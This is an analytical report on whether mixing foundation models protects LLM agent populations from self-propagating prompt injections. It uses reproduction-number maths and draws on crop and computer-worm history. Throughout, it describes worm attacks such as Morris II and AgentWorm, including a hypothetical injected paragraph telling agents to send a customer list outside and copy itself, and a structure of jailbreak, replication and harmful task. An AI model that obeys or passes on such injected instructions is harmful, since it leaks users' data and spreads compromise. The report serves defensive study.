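# Model diversity as protection against spreading prompt exploits, and the record of N-version software

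## The question, and the terms it needs

Some programs now use a language model to read documents and messages, decide how to respond, and act. These programs read one another's output, so a hostile text that takes control of one can spread to others. One possible defence is to make the programs differ, in the hope that a text written to take control of one will fail on the others.

Suppose a hundred assistants of this kind prepare weekly reports at a firm. An outsider slips a paragraph into a supplier's document on the shared drive. The paragraph instructs any assistant that reads it to send the customer list to an outside address and to copy the paragraph word for word into its next report. One assistant reads the document and complies, and on Monday ten others read its report. If all hundred run the same language model, the paragraph has roughly the same chance of working on each of them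 as it had on the first. Now suppose fifty run a model from another company. The paragraph may fail on all fifty, so that it reaches fewer assistants and may stop spreading early. Or it may work on them just as well, in which case the firm has paid for two suppliers and gained no protection against this threat. Which outcome is closer to the truth depends mainly on how often a text that works on one model also works on another.

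### Agents and hostile text

An agent is a program in which a language model reads text, decides on actions and carries them out with tools such as an email account or a database. The trained language model it runs on is its foundation model, or its host model when the agent is the target of an attack. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term scaffolding for the software around the model, which consists of the tools, the memory and the means of exchanging messages. Their *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* is a guide for organisations from the Australian research body Gradient Institute. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. A filter is a separate program or model that inspects text going into or out of the agent and blocks what it classifies as hostile.

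A language model receives its system prompt, the user's request and the contents of any document it opens as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in material the agent will read, written to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) notes that the OWASP Foundation, which publishes rankings of software security risks, lists prompt injection as the top risk to applications that use language models.

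A self-propagating exploit is a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass the injection on. Researchers first demonstrated such exploits in 2024. In March, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, which spread among email assistants in a laboratory. An assistant stored a poisoned message, retrieved it later while drafting an email, and reproduced it in the text it sent. In October, Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, sent a similar text through a line of cooperating agents, starting from an infected document much like the one on the firm's shared drive. They then released it in a simulated town whose inhabitants talked in random pairs.

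Both were demonstrations under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed spreading through public email. Demonstrations have since moved to other kinds of agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of thirty-six attacks delivered through prompts, describes AgentHopper, which spreads among coding assistants through shared code repositories. For the present question, the 2024 set-ups are also limited by the uniformity of their populations. Cohen and colleagues assumed that the assistants were clients of the same application, and every inhabitant of Lee and Tiwari's town ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

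Cohen and colleagues give a formal description of the text itself. It has three parts: a jailbreak *j*, which gets the model to obey what follows; an instruction *r* to copy the input into the output; and instructions *m* for the harmful task. Write G for the model and ‖ for the joining of texts. A prompt replicates itself if

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

where *pre* and *suf* are harmless surrounding text and p₂ is the product of the harmful task, such as a list of stolen names. The surroundings change from one message to the next, while *j*, *r* and *m* come out as they went in, so the next model to read the output faces the same instructions. The authors consider the jailbreak the only part that is hard to write, and add that many different jailbreaks would serve.

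If models differ in which jailbreaks they obey, a text is likely to fail at *j* when it crosses from one model to another. It can also fail at *r*, because a model may obey the attacker but garble the copy. Lee and Tiwari kept a separate category for such failures. An injection that steals data from two models may not spread through both.

In this report, a payload is the specific text that carries an exploit. Both 2024 papers use the word more narrowly, for the harmful task or its output. A payload as defined here does not change after it is sent, so the same text succeeds or fails on each new agent. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) instead uses its own language model to work out a new attack for each computer it reaches. It is much less clear that differences between targets would hinder a worm that can analyze them first.

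### How far a payload gets

The reproduction number, R, is a measure from epidemiology, used here for the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. New infections increase on average when R is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. If ten assistants read each infected report and the paragraph succeeds with three of them, R is 3, and the new infections run 3, 9, 27 until the paragraph begins to reach assistants it already controls. If it succeeds with only one reader in twenty, R is 0.5 and the chain usually ends within a few steps. R0 is R at the start, when every agent is of the type the payload was made for and none is yet infected.

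Herd protection means that when enough members of a population cannot catch or pass on an infection, the risk falls for everyone, including those who can still catch it. An assistant on a vulnerable model is safer when most of the assistants whose reports it reads are immune, because the exploit seldom reaches it. In *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, Coffman and Gearhart (2019) apply the idea to ordinary software. They argue that diversity may or may not make any single copy of a program more secure, but that its purpose is to protect the population, much as immunization does.

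The comparison with a vaccine slightly overstates the protection that diversity gives. A vaccine has been shown to protect against a particular disease, whereas a second model only has a different chance of obeying a given payload, and the difference may be small. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a payload achieves the attacker's aim on a given model. The transfer fraction, *t*, is the payload's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. A payload that succeeds in 60 attempts out of 100 on its own model and in 15 out of 100 on another has a *t* of 0.25. At *t* = 0, agents on the second model are immune to that payload, and at *t* = 1 they are as vulnerable to it as agents on the first.

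A monoculture is a population whose members share the same design and therefore the same weaknesses. Reid and colleagues warn that one hostile prompt can trigger all the agents in such a system at once. They regard agents sharing a single underlying model as the status quo, because variety takes resources and one standard system is easier to maintain.

Buying models from two companies may not end a monoculture. Reid and colleagues point out that models with different names often share a basic architecture, much of their training data (such as large public collections of web pages) and similar training methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer that draws on the same work, concludes that agents on nominally different models can still form a monoculture. These similarities are a reason to expect *t* to be well above zero, but we can't work out its value from them, and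 counting the model names in a population is a poor substitute for measuring it.

### Voting and mixing

Engineers have used diversity to guard against shared faults for decades, though usually in an arrangement quite unlike the firm's hundred assistants. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs and picks the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a related two-version system in the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. The appeal is that if two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million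 uses.

A mixed population has no voter. Each agent reads the hostile text alone and acts on its own reading, with no second opinion before the customer list goes out. Diversity might still stop the text from spreading, if a compromised assistant passes it on in a report and the assistant that receives the report runs on a different model that doesn't follow it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, found that voting was comparatively rare as a security measure. They discuss separately the many proposals to vary the computers on a network so that an attack cannot spread broadly.

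A voting system with three versions can absorb one wrong answer, because the other two outvote it. In the mixed population, however, the first wrong answer is already a theft, and the defence can only limit how many follow. Writing about AI monocultures often concerns the voting case. Gradient Institute's explainer, for instance, is chiefly about agents that check one another's work and agree because they share a blind spot. Evidence of shared blind spots is only indirectly relevant to the spread of exploits, since a model can make the same factual mistakes as another and still refuse prompt injections that the other follows.

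Both arrangements, however, depend on the models failing on different inputs. Suppose an attacker has a hundred payloads and each of two models obeys ten of them. If they obey the same ten, every payload that takes over one model also takes over the other, so comparing their outputs reveals nothing, and in a mixed population the payload can spread from one type of agent to the other. If the two sets of ten do not overlap, a comparison exposes every successful attack, and each payload stays among agents of one type. Tested separately, the models look equally secure in both cases. The cases differ in coincident failure, which is the failure of two or more versions on the same input.

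That is why a 1986 software experiment is relevant to agents. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people at two universities would fail independently, and found that they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. For agents, the question is whether language models with overlapping training data fail any more independently than those programs did.

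The analogy is weak in places, mostly to the defender's disadvantage. Knight and Leveson drew their test inputs at random, but an attacker chooses the payload and can try it on both models before sending it. Littlewood and Strigini answer a general form of this objection by arguing that the system's owner still has to reason in probabilities, because the owner does not know what a deliberate attacker will send or when. That seems right, provided the probabilities describe the payloads attackers would send, including any written to work on several models. Two faulty programs may also give different wrong answers, which a voter can detect, whereas a prompt injection specifies the wrong answer, so the models that obey it will tend to fail in the same way.

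### What could vary, and what would count as evidence

An operator who wants a mixed population can vary the foundation model, the system prompt or the filter. Changing the model replaces the part that obeys or refuses the payload, but it makes the population harder to maintain and less predictable, as Reid and colleagues describe. Changing the system prompt takes little work beyond writing a new one, but it leaves the same underlying model, with whatever tendencies it learned in training.

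Filters are a less clear case because a filter reads the same text as the model it guards. An agent with a filter therefore resembles a two-version system, in which a payload has to get past both parts. Giving agents different filters also adds variety across the population. Some filters might make that variety less necessary. Cohen and colleagues designed one, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for similarity between a model's input and output, since a text that replicates must leave a copy of itself. This filter does not need to recognise any particular jailbreak, and an operator might reasonably put it on every agent. The risk is that a payload that gets past the filter on one agent can get past it on all of them.

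Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2004 that papers recommending diversity for security did not discuss how to evaluate a diverse design. Coffman and Gearhart later proposed that any measure of diversity's value should be based on how far an attacker can reuse a single exploit across the variants. For agents, this means running payloads made for one model unchanged on others and recording the results for each payload. Averages are not enough, because two models with the same average may be vulnerable to the same texts or to entirely different ones. The test also has to record whether a model copies the payload, not only whether it obeys it. To judge system prompts or filters, an experimenter would keep the model fixed and change only the part in question.

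Transfer tests still leave out the network, so a spreading experiment gives more direct evidence. The experimenter releases one payload into a population that runs entirely on model A, then into one that runs half on A and half on B, with the same pattern of contact, and counts the infected agents over time. A third population, entirely on B, is important but easy to omit. If B simply resists attacks better than A, replacing half the As with Bs will cut infections, but replacing all of them would cut infections further, and the benefit comes from B rather than from the mixture. The case for mixing is strongest when nobody knows in advance which model the next payload will suit. To test that case, the experiment needs payloads made for B as well as for A, and at least one attacker who knows that both models are present and designs a payload to work on both.

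## How a mix of models changes the spread of an exploit

A simple model shows how much protection a mix of models can give. Suppose agents meet at random, so the model an agent runs on doesn't affect whose messages it reads. Each infected agent reaches k others, and a share x_j of the population runs on model j. The payload succeeds on an agent running model j with probability s_j, where success means that the agent becomes infected and will pass the payload on.

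### Why the average matters

Take any one of the k agents that an infected agent reaches. It runs on model j with probability x_j, and if it does, the payload infects it with probability s_j. Adding up the possibilities gives the average of s over the population, and multiplying by k gives the reproduction number:

R = k × (x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + x₃s₃ + …)

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of agents that trade on financial markets, uses the single-model version, R = k·p. Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the probability that a reader follows the payload and passes it on.

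*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-propagating exploit on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents. The exploit succeeded in 84% of trials on the model Minimax-M2.5 and in 40% on Kimi-K2.5. Assuming that each agent has five contacts per cycle, the paper puts R0 at 4.20 for a population running only Minimax-M2.5 and 2.00 for one running only Kimi-K2.5. In a population split evenly between the two, R would be 5 × 0.62, or 3.10. Because this is an average, a mix can't lower R against any single payload more than running only the most resistant model would.

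Mixing models helps when different payloads suit different models. Suppose that one payload works only on model A and another only on model B, and that each has an R0 of 1.8 on its own model. Either payload can spread through a population that runs only the model it works on. In an even mix, R is 0.9 for both, so neither can keep spreading. *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* (Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer, 2014) reports a similar result from a mathematical model of two crop varieties and two pathogens. When each pathogen specialised in a different variety, a field planted with both varieties had less disease overall than a field planted with either one alone.

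Variety among models does much less to slow an exploit unless exploits are specialised to particular models. Wang and Saxena write that a monoculture removes the variation in p that would otherwise slow an exploit down, but in their formula variation alone does not change R. If half the agents are infected 80% of the time and the other half never, the exploit starts out spreading as fast as it would if every agent were infected 40% of the time. Lively (2010), in *The Effect of Host Genetic Diversity on Disease Spread*, notes a similar result in earlier models of animal disease, where hosts differed in their resistance to a single strain. Those differences had no effect on whether a disease emerged, although they could make an epidemic less severe. Lively got a different result by assuming that each type of host resists most strains and catches only its own.

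### Models that pass the payload on less reliably

We have assumed so far that every infected agent passes the payload on equally well, but some models obey a payload and then garble the copy. Suppose an infected agent running model j delivers a working copy to a fraction c_j of its k contacts.

It is tempting to multiply the average of s by the average of c, but this gives the wrong answer, because the agents that do the passing on are not a random sample of the population. They are the ones that the payload managed to infect. Suppose that k is 5 and the population is half A and half B. The payload infects A 80% of the time and B 40% of the time, so two-thirds of new infections are in agents on A. If A delivers working copies to 90% of its contacts and B to 20%, an infected A causes 2.7 new infections on average and an infected B causes 0.6. Weighting these by two-thirds and one-third gives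 an R of 2.0, whereas multiplying the averages gives 1.65. If the copying rates are the other way round, so that the model that is easier to infect is the poorer copier, R is only 1.3. The general formula is

R = k × (x₁s₁c₁ + x₂s₂c₂ + x₃s₃c₃ + …)

Epidemiologists track this with a next-generation matrix. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, the modeller has to follow new infections in each group separately. Each entry is the expected number of new cases in one group caused by one case in another. R0 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which infections multiply per generation once each group's share of the infected stops changing.

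Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, write such a matrix for unsafe behaviour spreading between agents on different model families. Their version is more general because the chance of infection can depend on the combination of sender and receiver. If, for instance, a model were more easily influenced by text in the style of its own family, the short formula above would no longer hold, and an operator would need a success rate for every pair of models.

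An agent can also pass an exploit on without carrying out its harmful task. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the exploit installed itself, carried out its harmful task and sent itself onward. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the harmful task but still spread the exploit. It passed the exploit on in 55% of trials, while all three steps succeeded in 40%. With five contacts, the higher figure gives an R of 2.75 instead of 2.00.

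From here on, every infected agent again passes the payload on equally well.

### The threshold and the largest share

If a fraction v of the population is immune, an exploit that would have infected R0 agents infects only R0(1 − v). This is below 1 when v is greater than

1 − 1/R0

This is the classical herd immunity threshold for a population that mixes at random. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*, a study of outbreaks in sixteen US states, uses it in the same form. For an R0 of 4 the threshold is 75%, and a population with a larger immune share than that has herd protection, as *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* explains for vaccination.

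When an exploit works on only one model, agents on every other model are immune, so the exploit dies out if the vulnerable model's share of the population is below 1/R0. With an R0 of 4, it dies out if the share is below a quarter. Lively derived the same condition for hosts and parasites. In a large population, a strain that infects one type of host spreads only if that type's share, multiplied by the number of hosts each infection reaches, is greater than 1.

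An attacker can target the most common model, so that model's share of the agents matters more than the number of models. For example, suppose any specialised payload has an R0 of 4. In a population of five models with 20% each, R is 0.8 whichever model the attacker picks, which is too low to spread. In a population of ten models, where one runs 55% of the agents and the other nine run 5% each, a payload for the dominant model has an R of 2.2 and spreads.

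Averages can hide this. Lively's best-known result is that the mean R0 over all strains equals the number of contacts divided by the number of host types. For the ten-model population, that mean is 0.4, which looks safe, but it gives the payload for the dominant model no more weight than a payload for a model that hardly anyone uses. Lively (2016) found that when parasites impose strong selection on their hosts, they come to match the common types on average, which helps disease to spread. Attackers don't need to evolve to target the most common model, since they can look up which one it is.

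The permissible share also differs between models, because some are easier to infect. Suppose that specialised payloads for two models had the R0 values that Zhang and colleagues estimated, 4.20 and 2.00. The first model would have to stay below 24% of the population and the second below 50%. These limits add up to only 74%, so no division of the population between the two models would stop both payloads. The operator would need at least one more model for the remaining 26%.

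### When the payload partly works on other models

Complete immunity is an ideal case. The transfer fraction, t, measures how far a real mix falls short of it, and a later section reports measured values. Suppose that a population has M equally common models and that a payload succeeds with probability s on the model it was made for and with probability t·s on each of the others. A randomly chosen agent runs on the target model with probability 1/M and on another with probability 1 − 1/M. The average success rate is therefore s/M + t·s(1 − 1/M). Multiplying by k, and writing R0 for k·s, gives

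R = R0 × [1/M + t(1 − 1/M)]

Mikaberidze and colleagues derived an expression of the same form for a field of n equally common crop varieties. In their model, each pathogen infects its preferred variety at one rate and all the others at a lower rate.

With an R0 of 4, the formula gives these values:

| Transfer fraction t | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | Limit for very many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
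| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.375 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 |

Eight models stop the exploit if t is 0 or 0.1, but they only slow it if t is 0.25 or 0.5. The limiting values in the last column follow from rearranging the formula:

R = R0·t + R0(1 − t)/M

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The first term, R0·t, is how far the exploit would spread if no agent ran on its target model. If R0·t is above 1, the exploit can spread among the other models alone, and adding more models will not stop it.

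King and Lively (2012), in *Does genetic diversity limit disease spread in natural host populations?*, considered it unclear how much diversity natural populations need to prevent spread. In this simplified setting there is an exact answer. As long as R0·t is below 1, the number of models has to be greater than

R0(1 − t)/(1 − R0·t)

With an R0 of 4, five models are enough to stop an exploit from spreading at t = 0. It takes seven at t = 0.1, seventeen at t = 0.2, and seventy-seven at t = 0.24. At t = 0.25, no number of models is enough. Few operators could maintain even seventeen foundation models, and there probably are not seventeen good ones whose weaknesses differ enough. In practice, reducing t slightly often helps more than adding several models.

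As the previous section noted, the comparison with vaccination is slightly generous to diversity. More exactly, running an agent on a different model is like giving it a vaccine with an efficacy of 1 − t. For a vaccine that does not always work, *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the threshold by the vaccine's efficacy to find the coverage needed. At an R0 of 4 and a t of 0.1, the share of agents on other models must therefore exceed 0.75/0.9, or 83%. At a t of 0.25, it would have to exceed 100%. The hepatitis study assumed an efficacy of 95%, which corresponds to a t of 0.05.

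The comparisons so far are between the mix and a uniform population that runs the model the payload was made for. That is appropriate if attackers target whatever model their victims use. If an attacker instead picks one of eight models blindly, the payload matches a uniform population's model only one time in eight. Averaged over all eight choices, that population's R equals the mixed population's, and the mix only makes the outcome more predictable. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (2026) makes a related point about animal hosts. Where parasites vary little, disease severity varies widely among uniform host populations, because each population is either mostly susceptible or mostly resistant.

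The predictability of a mixed population is valuable if mixing keeps R below 1. With an R0 of 4 and no transfer, the uniform population has a one-in-eight chance of an outbreak that reaches nearly every agent, while the mixed population has an R of 0.5 and sees only small clusters. With an R0 of 16, R in the mixed population is 2, so every payload can spread, but only among the eighth of the agents that run on its target model. Outbreaks are then more frequent than in the uniform population, but about one-eighth as large.

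### Slowing an exploit and stopping it

Reducing R from 4 to 2.25 slows the spread, but infections still grow exponentially because R remains above 1. Zhang and colleagues give the number of active OpenClaw agents as more than 40,000. If one agent is infected at the start, and we ignore that the exploit eventually runs out of new agents, the number of generations needed to reach 40,000 is ln 40,000 divided by ln R. This is about 7.6 generations when R is 4 and about 13 when R is 2.25, so using eight models with a transfer fraction of 0.5 delays the exploit by five or six generations.

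The length of that delay depends on how often agents read and write. For the assistants in the previous section, which exchange weekly reports, it is more than a month. For agents that answer messages every minute, it may be less than ten minutes. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the typical interval between one infection and the next was the same for every model tested, mainly because it depended on the schedule of agents' turns. A delay is useful only if someone notices the outbreak and acts on it before the delay ends.

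Without such a response, an exploit that spreads more slowly can still reach most of the population. Suppose that every infected agent is active for one generation and that each exposure gives the payload a fresh chance. The share Z that eventually becomes infected in a large outbreak then satisfies

1 − Z = (1/M)·e^(−R0·Z) + (1 − 1/M)·e^(−t·R0·Z)

where the right-hand side is the share of agents that escape every exposure. With an R0 of 4, a uniform population ends up about 98% infected. Eight models with a t of 0.5 reduce this only to about 83%. With a t of 0.25 the figure is about 36%, and the outbreak would also take some 33 generations to reach 40,000 agents by the earlier calculation. A mix that fails to stop an exploit may therefore still be worth having, but mainly when R is already close to 1.

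Chance also matters more near the threshold, because the first few infected agents may happen to infect nobody. Wang and Saxena calculate the probability that a single infected agent starts an outbreak that never dies out, treating each contact as an independent trial. If an exploit infects 10.7% of readers and each message has ten readers, R is 1.07 and the probability is 14%. With twenty readers it is 85%. With five contacts and eight models with a t of 0.25, it is about 58%, compared with nearly 100% for the uniform population. An attacker can also try more than once. If the attacker infects ten agents separately at the start in this mixed population, the chance that all ten chains die out is about one in six thousand.

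Below the threshold the situation is quite different. One infected agent leads on average to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected size of the whole outbreak, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

Wu and colleagues give the equivalent matrix formula for several model families. The expected outbreak from one starting point is 2 agents at an R of 0.5, between 6 and 7 at 0.85, and 20 at 0.95, so it grows steeply as R approaches the threshold. These figures are the same for a network of 4,000 agents as for one of 40,000, but the total increases with the number of starting points. When R is 0.85, an attacker who infects 100 agents directly can expect to reach about 670 in total.

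The operator can lose these gains by changing how agents communicate. R is a product, so an increase in k can cancel a reduction in average success. Using eight models with no transfer between them divides R by eight, but giving each message eight times as many readers restores it. Wang and Saxena point out that on a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the size of the population minus one. Even a well-chosen mix would probably not be enough on such a forum.

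### How the assumptions affect the result

The formula assumes random contact, a single fixed payload and no recovery within a generation. None of these assumptions holds in real populations, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

Contact is unlikely to be random. If agents on the same model mostly read one another, as they might when each department buys its own model, a payload reaches more vulnerable readers and R is higher than the formula predicts. A later section covers this problem. If an operator deliberately routed messages between unlike models, R would be lower than predicted. Contact may also be uneven. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. For the same average R, this unevenness makes a chain more likely to end early, but the outbreaks that survive can grow quickly.

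Assuming one fixed payload mostly overstates the protection that a mix of models gives. An attacker can release a separate payload for each common model, or write one that works on several, which in effect raises t. A payload can also make the infected agent try again after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three attempts on each target, which raised the success rate on all five models they tested. Retrying gives the largest proportional gain where a single attempt is least likely to succeed. The payload from the previous section succeeds 60% of the time on its own model and 15% on another, so t is 0.25. If three attempts are independent, the success rates become 94% and 39%, and t rises to 0.41. Transfer measured from single attempts would therefore understate the danger from an exploit that retries.

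Payloads may also deteriorate as they spread, in which case the formula overestimates the spread. When agents in the *AgentWorm* experiments had to retype the instructions, the wording became vaguer with each step and chains averaged three steps. When they passed on a link to a fixed web page, chains averaged 4.1 steps out of a maximum of five. An attacker who can host the payload avoids much of this decay.

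Recovery has the largest effect on the numbers. An agent that someone cleans before it has contacted all k others causes fewer infections than the formula assumes. Agents may also clean one another. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), targets sometimes persuaded an infected agent to rewrite the file that held the infection. But the formula gives each infected agent only one round of contacts, and an agent that nobody cleans will have many. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly restarted infected agents and never saw one remove the exploit by itself. They estimated that if operators cleaned only 5% of infected agents per cycle, the reproduction number over the whole life of an infection would be between 21 and 32, compared with 2 to 4.2 for one cycle. At 21, stopping the exploit would require that no model run more than about 5% of the agents, and it would be impossible with any t above 0.05.

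If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, the same model predicts that 37% to 58% of a uniform population would remain infected in the long run, which corresponds to a reproduction number of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Three equally common models would then be enough to stop a payload that did not transfer between models at all, and four would be enough at a t of 0.2. A small mix therefore helps much more when operators also find and clean infected agents quickly.

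## Diversity in crops and in computer networks

The calculations above assume that an exploit works much better on some hosts than on others. Many plant diseases and computer worms behave this way, and farmers and network engineers have tried to slow them by mixing hosts. Their experience gives some idea of how much mixing helps in practice.

### The corn blight of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1969. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University report on the epidemic, describes how a new race of the fungus, race T, then adapted to corn with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, which carries a few genes that a plant inherits only from its seed parent. Corn with the Texas type produces no working pollen, so seed companies that used it no longer had to remove tassels by hand when making hybrid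 seed. The gene that makes the pollen sterile also makes the plant's cells sensitive to a toxin that race T produces.

Most of the hybrid corn planted in 1970 had this cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives about 16%, and *When the Corn Died*, an article in the farming publication AgWeb, gives 25%.

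According to AgWeb, the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote in the spring of 1970 that the hybrids came from many different inbred lines and so varied genetically. That variety was in the genes of the nucleus, so it gave no protection against race T, which exploited a gene in the cytoplasm. A farmer who planted several hybrids as a precaution probably planted several with the same weakness.

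Wisconsin researchers had already seen signs of the problem with another disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn*, 2025), so the cytoplasm had to be the cause.

The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies solved the problem by switching almost all corn back to ordinary cytoplasm, which race T hardly harmed. The blight is strong evidence that a monoculture can fail all at once, but it doesn't show whether a mixture would have worked.

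### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Zhu and colleagues tested a mixture of rice varieties in *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (2000). Farmers in the Chinese province of Yunnan grew glutinous rice, which fetched a high price but was susceptible to a fungal disease called rice blast, and hybrid rice, which was more resistant. The researchers persuaded farmers to plant single rows of glutinous rice between groups of hybrid rows in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in control plots with only one variety, and those varieties yielded 89% more. According to a summary of the trial by ECHO, an organisation that advises small-scale farmers, farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the second year.

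The simplest explanation is that each susceptible plant had fewer susceptible neighbours, so a spore from an infected glutinous plant was likely to land on a hybrid and die. The hybrid rows may also have physically blocked spores from reaching the next glutinous row. Another possible explanation is induced resistance, in which a plant attacked by a strain that cannot infect it activates defences that also protect it against strains that could.

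Among agents, the benefit of having fewer susceptible neighbours is the herd protection already described. The barrier effect is less certain, because a resistant agent protects others only if the text has to pass through it to reach them, and messages normally go straight to their readers. For induced resistance, an agent that recognises an injection would have to warn its neighbours, and someone would have to build that warning mechanism.

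The increase in yield is weaker evidence of protection against disease than the reduction in disease, because mixing may have raised yields in other ways. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the glutinous plants, which were taller than the hybrids, caught more light in the mixtures. Rice Today (2002) reports that Sichuan Province tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001, when a drought kept blast low even in susceptible rice. The mixtures still produced 0.5 to 1 ton per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. Glutinous rice grown alone fell over after a rainstorm, while the glutinous plants in the mixtures stayed upright.

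Fang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control* that control also improved as the share of hybrid plants rose. For one pair of varieties, blast on the neck of the grain head disappeared at 12.4 hybrid plants to each glutinous plant, and blast on the leaves at about 15 to one. Glutinous plants then made up only 6% to 7% of the field. A field of hybrids alone would presumably have had little blast too, but farmers wanted the glutinous rice. Similarly, an operator who needs a vulnerable model for a small part of the work could gain a lot by using resistant models for the rest.

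Some pairs of varieties gave no control at all, as ECHO notes. The researchers had to find out by experiment which combinations worked.

### Other hosts and parasites

A single successful trial could reflect a lucky choice of crop and disease. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 2,004 measurements from 102 studies. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about half in crops and by about a fifth in other hosts. Studies that observed natural populations showed no consistent relationship, and some populations with more diversity had more disease. Such studies are hard to interpret partly because a parasite that kills the most common type leaves a more diverse population behind, so diversity can be a result of disease as well as a defence against it.

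Ekroth and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Host Genetic Diversity Limits Parasite Success beyond Agricultural Systems* (2019), covered only non-crop hosts. Across 67 measurements from 23 studies, parasites did worse overall in more genetically diverse host populations. The effect appeared for microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not for macroparasites, such as parasitic worms, and its size differed between laboratory and field studies.

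A larger analysis, *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, used 211 measurements from 48 studies, mostly of animals. Greater diversity reduced average parasite success by 0.29 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.02 to 0.57, so the true average could be close to zero. Diversity had no detectable effect on how much parasite success varied between populations. These data therefore do not show that mixed populations are generally more predictable, as the previous section derived. But the data pool many kinds of parasite, so the pattern could still hold for some.

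The researchers in Yunnan chose varieties for their differences in resistance and planted far more of the resistant one, so the 94% reduction there is a poor guide to what an arbitrary mixture would achieve.

### The argument over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security specialists, applied the farming argument to computers. It pointed out that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread quickly because the next machine was likely to run the same software. Spare computers protect a network against random breakdowns, but they don't help when they all have the same flaw. The paper called on governments to prevent any operating system from exceeding 50% of the installed base in government or in a critical industry, and claimed that this rule would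 make the risk of monoculture moot.

That claim was too strong. Under the simple threshold from the previous section, a limit of 50% stops a specialised worm only if its R0 is below 2. An internet worm can try thousands of addresses from each infected machine, so its R0 may be far higher. The limit would then still protect half the machines from that worm, a considerable benefit, but leave the other half exposed.

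The report also contains a counterexample, the Nimda worm, which could spread through any of five separate flaws in Microsoft's products. The same technique would let a worm carry one exploit for Windows and another for Linux, and a mixed network would then be almost as vulnerable as a uniform one. The attacker would still have to find a working flaw in each system, which takes time and skill.

Patching is an obvious alternative to diversity. A fix for the flaw that Slammer used had been available for six months when the worm spread. Geer and colleagues anticipated this argument and wrote that Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days and that few users could keep up. A mixed network might have fewer patches for each system, but its administrators would have to follow several sets.

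The report caused a dispute that was partly about competition policy. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company. Geer lost his job at the security firm @stake. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, @stake said that it had not approved the report and that it disagreed with the report's views.

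A more technical reply was that computers could have diversity without several suppliers. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that running one system everywhere, with automatic variation between copies, is a sensible defence. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley had proposed such variation in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), six years before the Geer report. They suggested randomising details of a program that do not affect what it is supposed to do.

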